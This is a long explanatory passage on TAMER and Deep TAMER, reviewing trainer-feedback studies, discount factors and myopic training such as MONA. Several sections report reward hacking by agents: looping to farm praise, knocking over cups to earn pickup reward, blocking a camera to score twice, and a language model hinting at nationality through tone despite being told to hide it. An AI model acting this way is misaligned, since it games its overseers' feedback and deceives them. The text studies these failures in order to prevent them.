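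Suppose the critic predicts a feedback of 1 − (a − 0.6)² for a steering angle a, and the actor outputs 0.2. The slope of the prediction there is −2 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.8, which is positive, so a larger angle should please the trainer more. With a step size of 0.1, the actor's output moves to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and further updates bring it closer to 0.6.

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes a version of Deep TAMER that works this way. Each time the program updates the feedback model, whether on new feedback or on samples from the buffer, it also updates the actor once. It adds random noise to the actor's proposals, so the agent explores by chance as well as in response to punishment, but it is still myopic.

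The actor adds a source of error that the original doesn't have. With four outputs, the program always finds the action with the highest prediction. An actor may lag behind the feedback model or settle on an action that is better only than similar ones.

### Fifty trainers and three visual tasks

CREW is a software platform for experiments with people and AI agents. As a demonstration, Zhang, Ji and Chen had 50 people train the continuous version of Deep TAMER on three tasks, using images as input:

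- **Bowling:** a modified version in which the agent sets the whole roll with one action, made up of a starting position, the distance before the ball curves and the direction of the curve.
- **Find Treasure:** the agent explores a maze, of which it sees only the parts it has visited, and has 15 seconds to reach a treasure.
- **Hide-and-Seek:** the agent has to catch a fleeing opponent in a similar maze.

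The trainers had five minutes for Bowling and ten for each of the other tasks. They also took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation. Zhang, Ji and Chen report most of their comparisons for the 15 people with the best test scores. In that group, Deep TAMER finished about 10 points ahead of two standard reinforcement learning methods in Bowling, learned faster in Find Treasure, and did about as well in Hide-and-Seek. The other methods learned from environment reward, which Deep TAMER did not receive, so roughly matching them in the hardest task is a respectable result. But selecting the best-scoring trainers makes the method look better than it would with an average user, particularly in Find Treasure, where the full group's agents did clearly worse.

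Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) reported a less favorable comparison in *GUIDE*. They used the same three tasks, with 50 trainers who had no previous knowledge of them. In Bowling, Deep TAMER performed about as well as their own method, also called GUIDE. In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher on average across all trainers, and up to 50 points higher for the 15 with the best test scores. More trainers also reached a given level of performance with GUIDE.

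The size of the study makes it unlikely that a few unusual trainers caused this difference. But the two methods differed in almost everything that might matter:

| | Deep TAMER (continuous version) | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's input | Separate positive or negative signals | A rating at every step, from the position of the mouse |
| Environment reward | Not used | Added to the feedback |
| Discount factor | 0 | 0.99 |
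| Delay | A window of 0.2–4 s in Bowling, 0.2–1 s in the mazes | A fixed shift of 2 s in Bowling, 1 s in the mazes |

GUIDE's environment reward included 10 points for reaching the treasure or catching the opponent, so the agent learned directly what counted as success. Deep TAMER had to learn this from the trainer. The study therefore supports using GUIDE when a programmer can supply such a reward. It can't show that looking further ahead is better, or that mouse ratings are better than key presses, because Zhang and colleagues changed both along with the reward. The comparison would have been more informative if Deep TAMER had received the same continuous ratings.

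### Old feedback and new standards

Warnell and colleagues put no limit on the size of the replay buffer and sampled from it uniformly. They therefore treated feedback from the start of a session as still valid at the end. This conflicts with an argument for the original TAMER, which is that its constant step size lets old labels fade as the trainer's standards rise.

Suppose a trainer approves of a mediocre throw 100 times (+1 each) before deciding that the agent should do better, and then disapproves of it 20 times (−1 each). Without a buffer, every update from then on pulls the prediction toward −1. With the buffer, the 120 stored labels have an average of (100 − 20) / 120 = 0.67. There are about ten buffer updates for every four from new feedback. If all of them pull equally hard, they pull the prediction toward

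(4 × (−1) + 10 × 0.67) / 14 = 0.19

The agent still predicts approval, and it takes about 43 disapprovals to bring the predicted value below zero. A trainer who sees little change after 20 may reasonably conclude that the feedback has no effect.

A related problem arises if trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, points out that TAMER, unlike COACH, assumes they don't. If they do, a trainer may have praised a throw only for being better than the last few. If the agent has improved ten minutes later, replaying that feedback still teaches it that the throw was good, even though the throw is now worse than usual. Deep COACH also has a replay buffer, but it weights a stored action by how likely the agent is to choose it now. This accounts for changes in the agent but not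 in the trainer.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for such changes in the ratings from the GUIDE study by comparing moments at least 100 time steps apart in which the agent did nearly the same thing. Trainers often rated these moments very differently, and the effect was clearer in the two maze tasks than in Bowling. Ji and Chen attribute it to rising expectations, since a trainer may praise exploration early and later want the agent to head for the goal. Fatigue or inattention could produce the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

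To fix this, they compared ratings only with others from about the same time. They took ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds' worth, and turned them into 45 pairs, each labeled with the moment the trainer had rated higher. If two ratings differed by less than 5 percent of the scale, they counted as a tie. A model then learned to predict these preferences instead of the ratings, and its predictions guided the agent after the trainer had left.

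When trained by the 15 trainers who scored best on the tests, agents that used this model did better in all three tasks than agents that used GUIDE's model of the raw ratings. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen compared ratings from any two points in the session instead. With all 50 trainers, however, the new model was slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure. Combining all 50 trainers' models by vote gave the best results overall.

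Ji and Chen's experiment suggests that ratings from different parts of a session don't share a common scale, although Deep TAMER assumes they do when it mixes them in its buffer. The experiment did not include Deep TAMER, so it doesn't measure how much old feedback harms Deep TAMER's learning. A designer could make the buffer favor recent feedback, but the agent would then train on early feedback less often and might forget sooner what it learned from it.

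## What studies of trainers show about the feedback people give

TAMER works best if the same action in the same state gets about the same feedback each time. Ji and Chen's comparison of early and late ratings suggested that this often doesn't happen. Other researchers studied trainers more directly and found that feedback also depends on what the trainer sees on the screen and how the agent behaved earlier.

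Since TAMER only needs to rank the actions in each state, such differences do harm only when they put the wrong action first.

### Trainers praise more than they punish

In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen study, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the simulated robot was generally at its worst. Over the whole session, 69.8 percent of all signals were positive. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Over the session, total positive feedback was larger than total negative feedback for 45 of the trainers and equal to it for the other one.

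Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten rows a game, and many of those agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more praise than disapproval, so good play doesn't explain the imbalance.

The balance of positive and negative feedback depends on the agent, though. When Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot in a small maze, all ten trainers with myopic agents gave mostly positive feedback, but most trainers whose agents looked far ahead gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer complained that the robot hardly responded to praise and that only the punishment key worked.

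An agent that adds up feedback over time may put off finishing a task to collect more praise. Early praise for a mediocre action may instead keep a TAMER agent from trying others. This may have happened to the hopeless Tetris agents that trainers praised, although the totals can't show whether early praise caused the poor play.

### What the screen shows changes the feedback

Li and colleagues tested whether trainers give more feedback if the agent displays information about itself. They recruited 70 people from more than ten countries to train Tetris agents online, as often as they liked for a week. They analyzed the results of 51, because the others never started or logged in with the wrong ID. Sixteen trainers saw the ordinary game, and another 16 also saw a graph of the rows the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

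The program based this uncertainty on how far the current state was from states where the trainer had already given feedback. It compared the states' features, found the three nearest and calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest one. With distances of 2, 4 and 10, U is 3.8. Any feedback on a placement lowers the uncertainty for similar states later, even if the feedback is careless or wrong.

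| | Ordinary game | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements during training, relative to the ordinary game | 1 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Feedback signals, relative to the ordinary game | 1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Rows per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Trainers who saw either the performance graph or the uncertainty graph gave significantly more feedback in total than those with the ordinary game. The performance graph seems to have increased feedback mainly by keeping people training longer, since these trainers gave only about 40 percent as much feedback per placement as those with the ordinary game. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave about 30 percent more per placement.

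The group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents on average. But neither group's final score differed significantly from the ordinary game's, so the experiment doesn't establish that either graph made the agents better or worse. It does show that much more feedback doesn't guarantee better play.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the management saying "you get what you measure". Trainers who could see the agent's score tried to raise it, and trainers who could see its uncertainty tried to lower it. In later training, the second group commented on a much wider range of boards, including many with the pile highest in the middle, which Li and colleagues thought were of little use for learning. Within this group, trainers who commented on a narrower range had better agents. The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results.

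It also fits how the agent learns, since feedback about unusual boards changes the shared weights and can worsen the predictions for common ones.

### Trainers who think they are only judging

Knox and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they know they are teaching. The researchers told 27 students that a Tetris agent would learn from their feedback, and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which might leave them with worse agents. Others expected the teachers to pay more attention and train better ones.

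The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and the resulting agents played about equally well. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. For both measures, the data fit "no difference" more than four times as well.

This mildly supports TAMER's treatment of feedback as a judgment of a move, because people who thought they were only judging moves gave feedback that taught the agent just as well. However, the researchers compared the amount of feedback and its results, so the two groups could still have judged particular placements differently.

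### Agents that misbehave for attention

In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent can get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer goes quiet. The agents tracked how often the trainer had recently given feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recent steps counted so heavily that one step without feedback after a long run of it lowered the value from 1 to 0.2. The lower the value, the more likely the agent was to pick a placement it rated as poor.

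A second group of agents misbehaved in the same way, but each agent did so when a trainer in the first group went silent, rather than when its own trainer did. A third group always played greedily.

Across all trainers, the amount of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the greedy agents learned to play better. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten rows a game, because bad moves stand out only when the agent otherwise plays well. Among these trainers, those whose silence caused the misbehavior gave the most feedback, but the difference from the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

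Knox and colleagues call this the first causal link between misbehavior and a teacher's attention, but the evidence does not support that claim. The selection kept 16 of the 19 trainers who had greedy agents but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups. The trainers who remained may have been more skilled or more patient than the rest, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

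The researchers suggest two reasons why misbehaving agents learned less. Feedback on poor placements mostly helps a model distinguish bad moves from mediocre ones, while a greedy agent has to pick out the best one. The trainers may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

### Praise depends on what the agent usually does

The experiments so far mostly concern how much feedback people give. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier behavior can lead one trainer to praise an action and another to punish the same action.

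Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same path, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. The dogs differed only in the first two rounds. Some had walked straight through the forbidden cells, some had already taken the longer path, and some had taken the best one. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats. The ratings for the first step of the last round were:

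| The dog's earlier behavior | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than in the last round | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better than in the last round | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step from the same cell thus tended to get praise if the dog had improved and punishment if it hadn't. No function of state and action alone can produce both responses. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers praise less as an agent improves, but tiredness could explain that. Tiredness is a much less likely explanation here because every participant rated only three short rounds.

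MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return if the agent behaves as usual from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the agent usually does. As the agent improves, fewer actions are better than usual, so the trainer has fewer actions to praise.

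The dog experiment only partly fits this. The dog that hadn't changed and the dog that had become worse both got negative feedback, and the difference between them was not significant. Feedback based purely on the advantage would have been about zero for the unchanged dog and lowest for the one that had become worse. The participants seem to have both compared the dog with how it had behaved earlier and judged the step wrong in itself.

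### How praise for improvement misleads a regression

Suppose a dog can reach the house through the garden, by a detour or by the direct path, and the trainer values these routes at 0, 3 and 4. If the trainer's feedback is exactly the advantage, it depends on the dog's habit:

| The dog's usual route | Feedback for the garden | Feedback for the detour | Feedback for the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
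| Garden | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Detour | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| Direct path | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Every row ranks the three routes correctly, so a TAMER agent that learned from a single row would choose the direct path. But the rows use different scales, and an agent whose behavior changes learns from several of them.

Suppose the agent keeps a separate prediction for each route and uses a step size of 0.5. It usually goes through the garden. The first two times it tries the detour, the delighted trainer gives +3, so the prediction rises to 1.5 and then 2.25. Once the detour becomes a habit, the trainer stops praising it. Because the agent ignores silence, the prediction stays at 2.25.

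Later, the agent explores and takes the direct path twice. This is only a small improvement on the detour, so the trainer gives +1 each time. The prediction for the direct path rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and the agent goes back to the detour. Further rewards of +1 could never raise the prediction above 1. The agent has learned to prefer the second-best route even though the trainer has consistently rewarded improvement.

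### TAMER's reply

In 2009, eight years before this criticism, Knox and colleagues conjectured that trainers reward improvement more than absolute quality. They added that trainers usually accept any of several good-enough behaviors, and that trainers may accept more behaviors if they get bored and fewer if the agent does better than expected.

Their remedy was the recency weighting that a constant step size provides. In the example of the dog's three routes, it works as soon as the trainer objects to the detour. A single signal of −1 gives

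2.25 + 0.5 × (−1 − 2.25) = 0.625

which is below the 0.75 for the direct path, so the agent switches. But the remedy depends on that objection. An old label fades only when the agent gets new feedback on the same action or a similar one, and a trainer who merely stops praising the detour provides none.

Real trainers may well give negative feedback to an agent that keeps taking a longer path. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, participants who had already watched the dog take the longer path twice gave it clearly negative feedback the third time. However, they had a rating scale after every step, and a trainer with two feedback keys may find it easier to press neither. Correcting the model also takes many more feedback signals with a step size of 0.01, or when a replay buffer like Deep TAMER's keeps training the model on earlier praise.

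### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH using simulated trainers. The task was to cross a grid of 8 by 5 cells while avoiding the cells directly between start and goal. They ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly unless feedback could also affect earlier actions |
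| Action: the same, plus +1 for each correct move | Did poorly | Learned well, slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement: the advantage | Struggled for a long time, and 14% of runs still did poorly after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. The comparison therefore shows that mismatched feedback can make a learner do worse, but not how often people would give such feedback. The simulated trainer also had exact access to the agent's policy, while a person has to guess it from the agent's behavior.

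According to the paper, the version of TAMER in this test changed its prediction by α × f after each signal f, instead of the usual α × (f − prediction). The program therefore added up all past feedback, and older signals kept their full weight. Suppose a trainer approves of an action ten times (+1 each) and then starts to disapprove (−1 each). With the paper's step size of 0.2, the prediction falls below zero after 11 disapprovals, compared with three under the usual rule.

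The test thus left out the recency weighting that Knox and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, so the 29 percent is not a fair estimate of how often standard TAMER would fail. The simplified rule also removes one of TAMER's known weaknesses, which is that weak praise can lower a prediction. This happened in the TurtleBot experiment, where the robot stopped doing what the trainer had just rewarded.

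### Is praise a signal or an incentive?

A trainer can use praise as an incentive for the learner to maximize, or as a signal that an action was right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these people have in mind. They looked for *positive circuits*, loops of behavior that an agent can repeat forever, earning net positive feedback on each pass. A trainer who uses praise as an incentive should avoid creating these loops, because a learner that wants praise would keep repeating them, while a trainer who uses praise as a signal doesn't have this reason to avoid them.

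In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by different virtual dogs that had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Feedback from 36 of the people contained at least one positive circuit, even when judged by their own estimates of which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would welcome. A second version produced nearly the same result, whether the scale offered only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or only scolding and praise.

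Ho and colleagues then had people train a single dog, which improved on a fixed schedule regardless of the feedback. Praise for correct steps gradually declined, but these steps still earned about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 after the dog had done the task perfectly for seven simulated days. MacGlashan and colleagues' account predicts the decline but not the remaining praise, because a dog that already does everything right can't do better than usual. Participants also judged the dog's ability much more accurately than its improvement from day to day, which would make it hard for them to base their feedback on improvement alone.

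In the last three studies, 540 people trained virtual dogs or a virtual child that learned from their feedback. Some learners tried to maximize total feedback, while others used it as evidence of which actions the trainer wanted. Trainers could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were far more successful at teaching the whole task to learners that used feedback as evidence. When a feedback-maximizing learner went back and forth to collect praise, people praised the intermediate steps no less than they did with the other kind. Simulated trainers that mainly rewarded reaching the goal could teach every learner, so both kinds were able to learn the task.

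These results favor TAMER's interpretation of feedback over an ordinary reinforcement learner's. If praise means "right" and punishment means "wrong", an agent can choose an action using only the immediate feedback. However, Ho and colleagues didn't test TAMER. Their second kind of learner inferred which complete behavior the trainer probably wanted, whereas TAMER predicts a numerical feedback value for each action.

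Some trainers also judged where the learner ended up rather than the action it took. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people praised a dog's correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A TAMER agent with such a trainer could get stuck moving back and forth between two cells of the path. If its first move from the lower cell is up and its first move from the upper cell is down, both earn praise, so it may keep repeating them. These trainers might have corrected a dog they saw pacing back and forth, but each dog in this experiment took only one step.

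Trainers sometimes use feedback to steer what a robot does next, as they did in Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen. They could attach feedback to an object there, and Knox and colleagues point out that 15 of 18 trainers gave positive feedback on an empty bowl or tray that the robot hadn't yet touched. An agent could show its plans so that people can comment on them, but Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions.

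## Why choosing the best immediate feedback avoids some failures of reward maximization

Because trainers tend to praise more than they punish, an agent that tries to collect praise may never finish its task. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and it is their main argument for a low discount factor in episodic tasks that end at a goal.

In most tasks, an agent can stay where it is or return to an earlier state, for instance by walking in a circle. If most feedback is positive, at least one of these loops probably earns more praise than punishment on each pass. For an agent with γ = 1, such a loop has infinite value because the agent can repeat it forever. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the feedback, so every path to the goal has finite value, however much the trainer praises the last step. The agent therefore prefers the loop to reaching the goal.

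A discount factor slightly below 1 makes the loop's value finite, but often still too large. Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that yields an average reward of 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, its value is about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be higher than that of any path to the goal.

An agent with γ = 0 never compares the loop with the goal, because it considers only the next signal.

An agent that adds up feedback will go in circles only if its algorithm can find the loop and the trainer lets it continue. A person who watches a robot pace back and forth may well start to punish it. Knox and Stone reply that trainers may find it very unnatural to give feedback that leaves no loop with a positive total.

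### A loop next to the goal

Suppose a robot stands in a cell next to its goal. "Forward" takes it to the goal, earns +1 and ends the episode. "Back" takes it one cell farther from the goal and earns −0.2. From there, "return" brings it back and earns +0.8. This feedback is sensible because stepping away from the goal is a mistake and returning corrects it.

A myopic robot compares +1 with −0.2 and goes forward. A robot that looks ahead also considers stepping back and returning over and over. Each pass takes two steps, so the loop is worth

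(−0.2 + 0.8γ) / (1 − γ²)

while going forward is worth 1 at any discount factor.

| γ | Value of going forward | Value of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 1 | unbounded |

The two values are equal when γ² + 0.8γ = 1.2, at γ ≈ 0.77. Above that, the robot chooses the loop. At γ = 1, every extra pass adds 0.6, so the robot can always increase its total by delaying the goal for another pass.

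A γ of 0.7 would work here, but a designer can't know the safe limit in advance because it depends on the feedback. If a lenient trainer gave +0.5 for stepping back, the limit would fall to about 0.41. The myopic robot would still go forward, since 1 is more than 0.5.

How much a discount factor reduces the value of later feedback also depends on the length of a time step. Knox and Stone found that earlier systems learning from human feedback had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is usual for programmed rewards. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second away counted for 13 percent of its value.

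The trainer could try to fix the problem by praising the goal more. At γ = 0.99, this would take a signal of nearly 30, and at γ = 1 no finite signal would be enough. Withholding praise for "return" would be easier, and would bring the total for each pass down to −0.2. But with γ = 1 the trainer has to prevent a positive total on every loop in the task, including long ones that are hard to notice. With a myopic agent, the trainer only has to give the right action the best feedback in each state.

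### Subtracting the same amount from every signal

Now subtract 1 from every signal in the example. "Forward" earns 0, "back" −1.2 and "return" −0.2. The myopic robot still goes forward, because 0 is more than −1.2. The robot with γ = 1 now goes forward too, since each pass through the loop costs 1.4. (Subtracting anything more than 0.3 would have the same effect, because the loop originally earned 0.3 per step.)

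The trainer ranks the actions the same way as before, yet the second robot behaves differently. Subtracting a constant from the feedback at every step lowers the total for a long episode more than for a short one, which gives the robot a reason to finish. Adding a constant gives it a reason to continue. A myopic agent compares only the immediate feedback for each action, and the constant shifts all of those values equally, so its choice doesn't change.

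This difference matters in practice because people have no natural zero point for their feedback. A generous trainer and a strict one may agree on the best action in every state and still produce opposite behavior in an agent that maximizes total feedback.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) describes a similar problem with reward models that learn from people's choices between two short stretches of behavior. If both stretches are the same length, adding a constant to the predicted reward at every step changes both totals equally. The choices therefore can't determine the constant, even though it may affect whether an agent that plans with the model tries to finish the task.

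Making all feedback negative would remove the positive loops, but Knox and Stone reject this solution because it assumes that every way of ending an episode is good. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and one step from a pit. Each step toward the goal earns +1, and falling into the pit earns −1. If the designer subtracts 2 from every signal, walking to the goal totals −5 and falling into the pit totals −3. A robot that maximizes total reward with γ = 1 then jumps into the pit. A myopic robot walks to the goal with or without the subtraction.

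Subtracting a different amount in each state works better. Knox and colleagues prove that if the best available reward is exactly 0 in every state, the greedy action is optimal at any discount factor. No policy can then earn more than 0 in total, and an agent that always takes the best action earns 0. In the loop example, "forward" and "return" would both earn 0 and "back" would earn −1.2, so the agent would gain nothing by going around the loop. However, a designer who trusts the feedback enough to make this correction doesn't need the agent to plan, because taking the action with the best immediate feedback gives the same result with less computation.

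A myopic agent therefore isn't affected by how generous the trainer is in a particular state, but it can be misled by the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose the cell farther from the goal has a potential of 2, and the cell next to the goal and the goal itself have 0. With γ = 1, "back" then earns −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, more than the +1 for "forward", so the myopic robot steps back. An agent that adds up all the rewards isn't misled, because it loses the 2 when it returns.

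These comparisons apply to a feedback model that is already trained. Subtracting 1 from each of the trainer's signals during training would also change how a TAMER agent learns, because the agent ignores signals of zero and tries new actions when it predicts negative feedback for the old ones.

### Counting the future twice

The loop is attractive partly because the robot gets no more praise once it finishes. Knox and Stone therefore also considered a continuing version of the task. When the robot reaches the goal, the program puts it back at the start, and feedback from the next attempt counts toward the same return. For any γ below 1, adding a constant c to every signal then changes every policy's value by the same amount, c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same.

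In the example, suppose the robot restarts in the cell from which it can "return". "Forward" and "back" now both lead to that cell, so "forward" is better by 1.2 at any discount factor. But the loop can again earn more reward if the robot restarts n steps further back and the trainer gives no feedback during those steps. A full round then earns 1.8 in n + 2 steps, while the loop earns 0.3 per step. When n is greater than 4, the loop earns more per step, and an agent with γ close enough to 1 will choose it.

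In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace failures of this kind to rewards that mix what a person wants for its own sake with what merely leads to it. In their three-state example, the agent spends a long time in a waiting state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the waiting state.

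Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1 percent chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the feedback for the intermediate state is +5 because that state leads to the goal. Counting this feedback as reward, full rounds earn about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of the two kinds of reward has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

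A trainer who judges actions by their long-term effects produces this mixture on purpose, so an agent that adds up the signals counts the future twice. Setting γ to 0 makes the agent myopic, which avoids the double counting but works only if the trainer's feedback accounts for long-term effects. In the three-state example, a myopic agent would do well if the trainer scored each action by the long-term value of the state it leads to. The intermediate state has a higher value than the waiting state, and the goal has the highest, so the agent would keep moving. If the trainer considered only immediate rewards, the agent would never leave the waiting state, because the next state gives a reward of −1.

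Marklund and colleagues also describe a case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward model stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because the model rewarded it for being there.

### No incentive to set up later praise

An agent that maximizes total feedback can also gain by creating situations in which praise is easy to get. Suppose a trainer gives a household robot −0.5 for knocking over a cup and +1 for picking it up. With γ = 1, the robot gains 0.5 each time it knocks over a cup and picks it up. A myopic robot picks up cups but has no reason to knock them over, because the praise for picking one up doesn't affect the feedback it predicts for knocking one over.

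*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that the designer would not want. An overseer judges how useful each action will be in the future, and training optimizes only the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's approval.

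In one of Farquhar and colleagues' test environments, an agent has to push a box into a hole. A camera detects the box going in, which ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a second box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves. They also prove more generally that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its present action, but not any later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to influence all of them.

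The protection depends on the overseer judging actions by their expected results, before seeing the actual ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. In their artificial data, nationality determined the correct decision. In one version, a second model made a decision from each summary, and the first model's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though its training was myopic.

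TAMER trainers may also wait to see an action's result before giving feedback, as the Deep TAMER trainers probably did when they watched the pins fall in Bowling. An action can then earn praise by changing what the trainer sees a few seconds later. This is probably harmless in Bowling, where the result is easy to check, but an agent that could hide the result might learn to do so.

### What can still go wrong

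A myopic agent still tries to get the best feedback for its present action, even if the action only looks good. If a cleaning robot trained with TAMER can push dirt under a rug in one movement, and the trainer mistakes this for cleaning, the robot learns to hide dirt. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking. Their method, MONA, doesn't prevent it, but they think it is often easier to detect than reward hacking that takes many steps.

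An action might also interfere with the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes that the agent take one action but ask for feedback on another, which it chooses separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the agent doesn't credit that action with the resulting praise. The study also tests whether myopia is enough without this separation, using TAMER-style agents, which ask about the action they take.

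If a trainer mistakenly gives the wrong action the most praise, a myopic agent with a perfect feedback model will choose that action. The agent can also go in circles if each step of the circle has the best predicted feedback in its state, as can happen when a trainer praises any step onto the path. Setting γ to 0 removes only the loops that attract the agent because of their total predicted feedback.

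The feedback model makes errors, and greedy choice favors actions whose predictions are too high. Suppose 30 Tetris placements are equally good and the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 30 predictions will then be too high by about 1 on average. During training, the trainer can correct this because the agent tries the overrated placement and gets feedback on it, but no one corrects the errors that remain after the trainer leaves.

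A single error in the feedback model does less damage to a myopic agent than to one with γ = 1. If the model wrongly predicts +0.1 for standing still in one cell, an agent with γ = 1 will go there from anywhere it can and stay forever. A myopic agent acts on the error only if it reaches that cell and 0.1 is the best prediction there.

A myopic agent also gets no guidance from a trainer who praises it only for reaching the goal, because it has no reason to prefer one earlier action over another. A planner with γ = 0.9 that knows how actions change the state could find its way to the goal from a distance.

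### What the trainer has to do instead

The trainer of a myopic agent has to do the planning that the agent doesn't do. Suppose an assistant program sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good idea. If the program looked ahead, the trainer could wait for the reply and reward or punish that outcome. The trainer of a myopic program has to judge the email itself, because rewarding or punishing the reply won't change the feedback the program predicts for sending the email unless the training method connects the two.

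A myopic agent can't find another route when its usual path is closed, as with the robot that still turned left into a blocked corridor. A higher discount factor solves this only if the feedback identifies the agent's intended destination. Knox and Stone compare two kinds of feedback. The first gives +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so a planner can use it to find a detour. The second gives +1 for every step that follows the desired policy and −1 for every other step. It doesn't separately identify the goal, so a planner learns only which steps the trainer wanted before the path was blocked.

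Myopia also limits how far an agent can surpass its trainer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would have had great difficulty learning this move, known as "Move 37", because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. A TAMER trainer who saw the move would probably give it negative feedback.

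The agent can still play better than the trainer. Most Deep TAMER agents did in Bowling, where the trainers could see when a throw was good. But a myopic agent that predicts the trainer's feedback perfectly will avoid a better strategy that looks like a mistake to the trainer.

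## Experiments that vary how far ahead the agent looks

Researchers who trained agents with human feedback used low discount factors (γ) for years before anyone tested that choice. Knox and Stone collected the values these researchers had used in 2012, some of them by email. By comparison, γ is rarely below 0.9 for programmed rewards.

| System | Kind of task | γ | Weight of feedback ten steps later |
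|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Episodic | 0 | 0 |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 3% |
| Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot | Episodic | 0.75 | 6% |
| A robot that took feedback and guidance | Continuing | 0.75 | 6% |
| A robot trained by voice | Episodic | 0.9 | 35% |
| A robot taught by imitation and live feedback | Continuing | 0.9 | 35% |
| A controller for a prosthesis | Continuing | 0.99 | 90% |

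The prosthesis controller used 5-millisecond steps, so its ten steps lasted only a twentieth of a second. None of these projects had studied how the discount factor affects learning from people. Knox and Stone suspected that the low discount factors had helped keep agents out of positive circuits.

### Nineteen fixed feedback models

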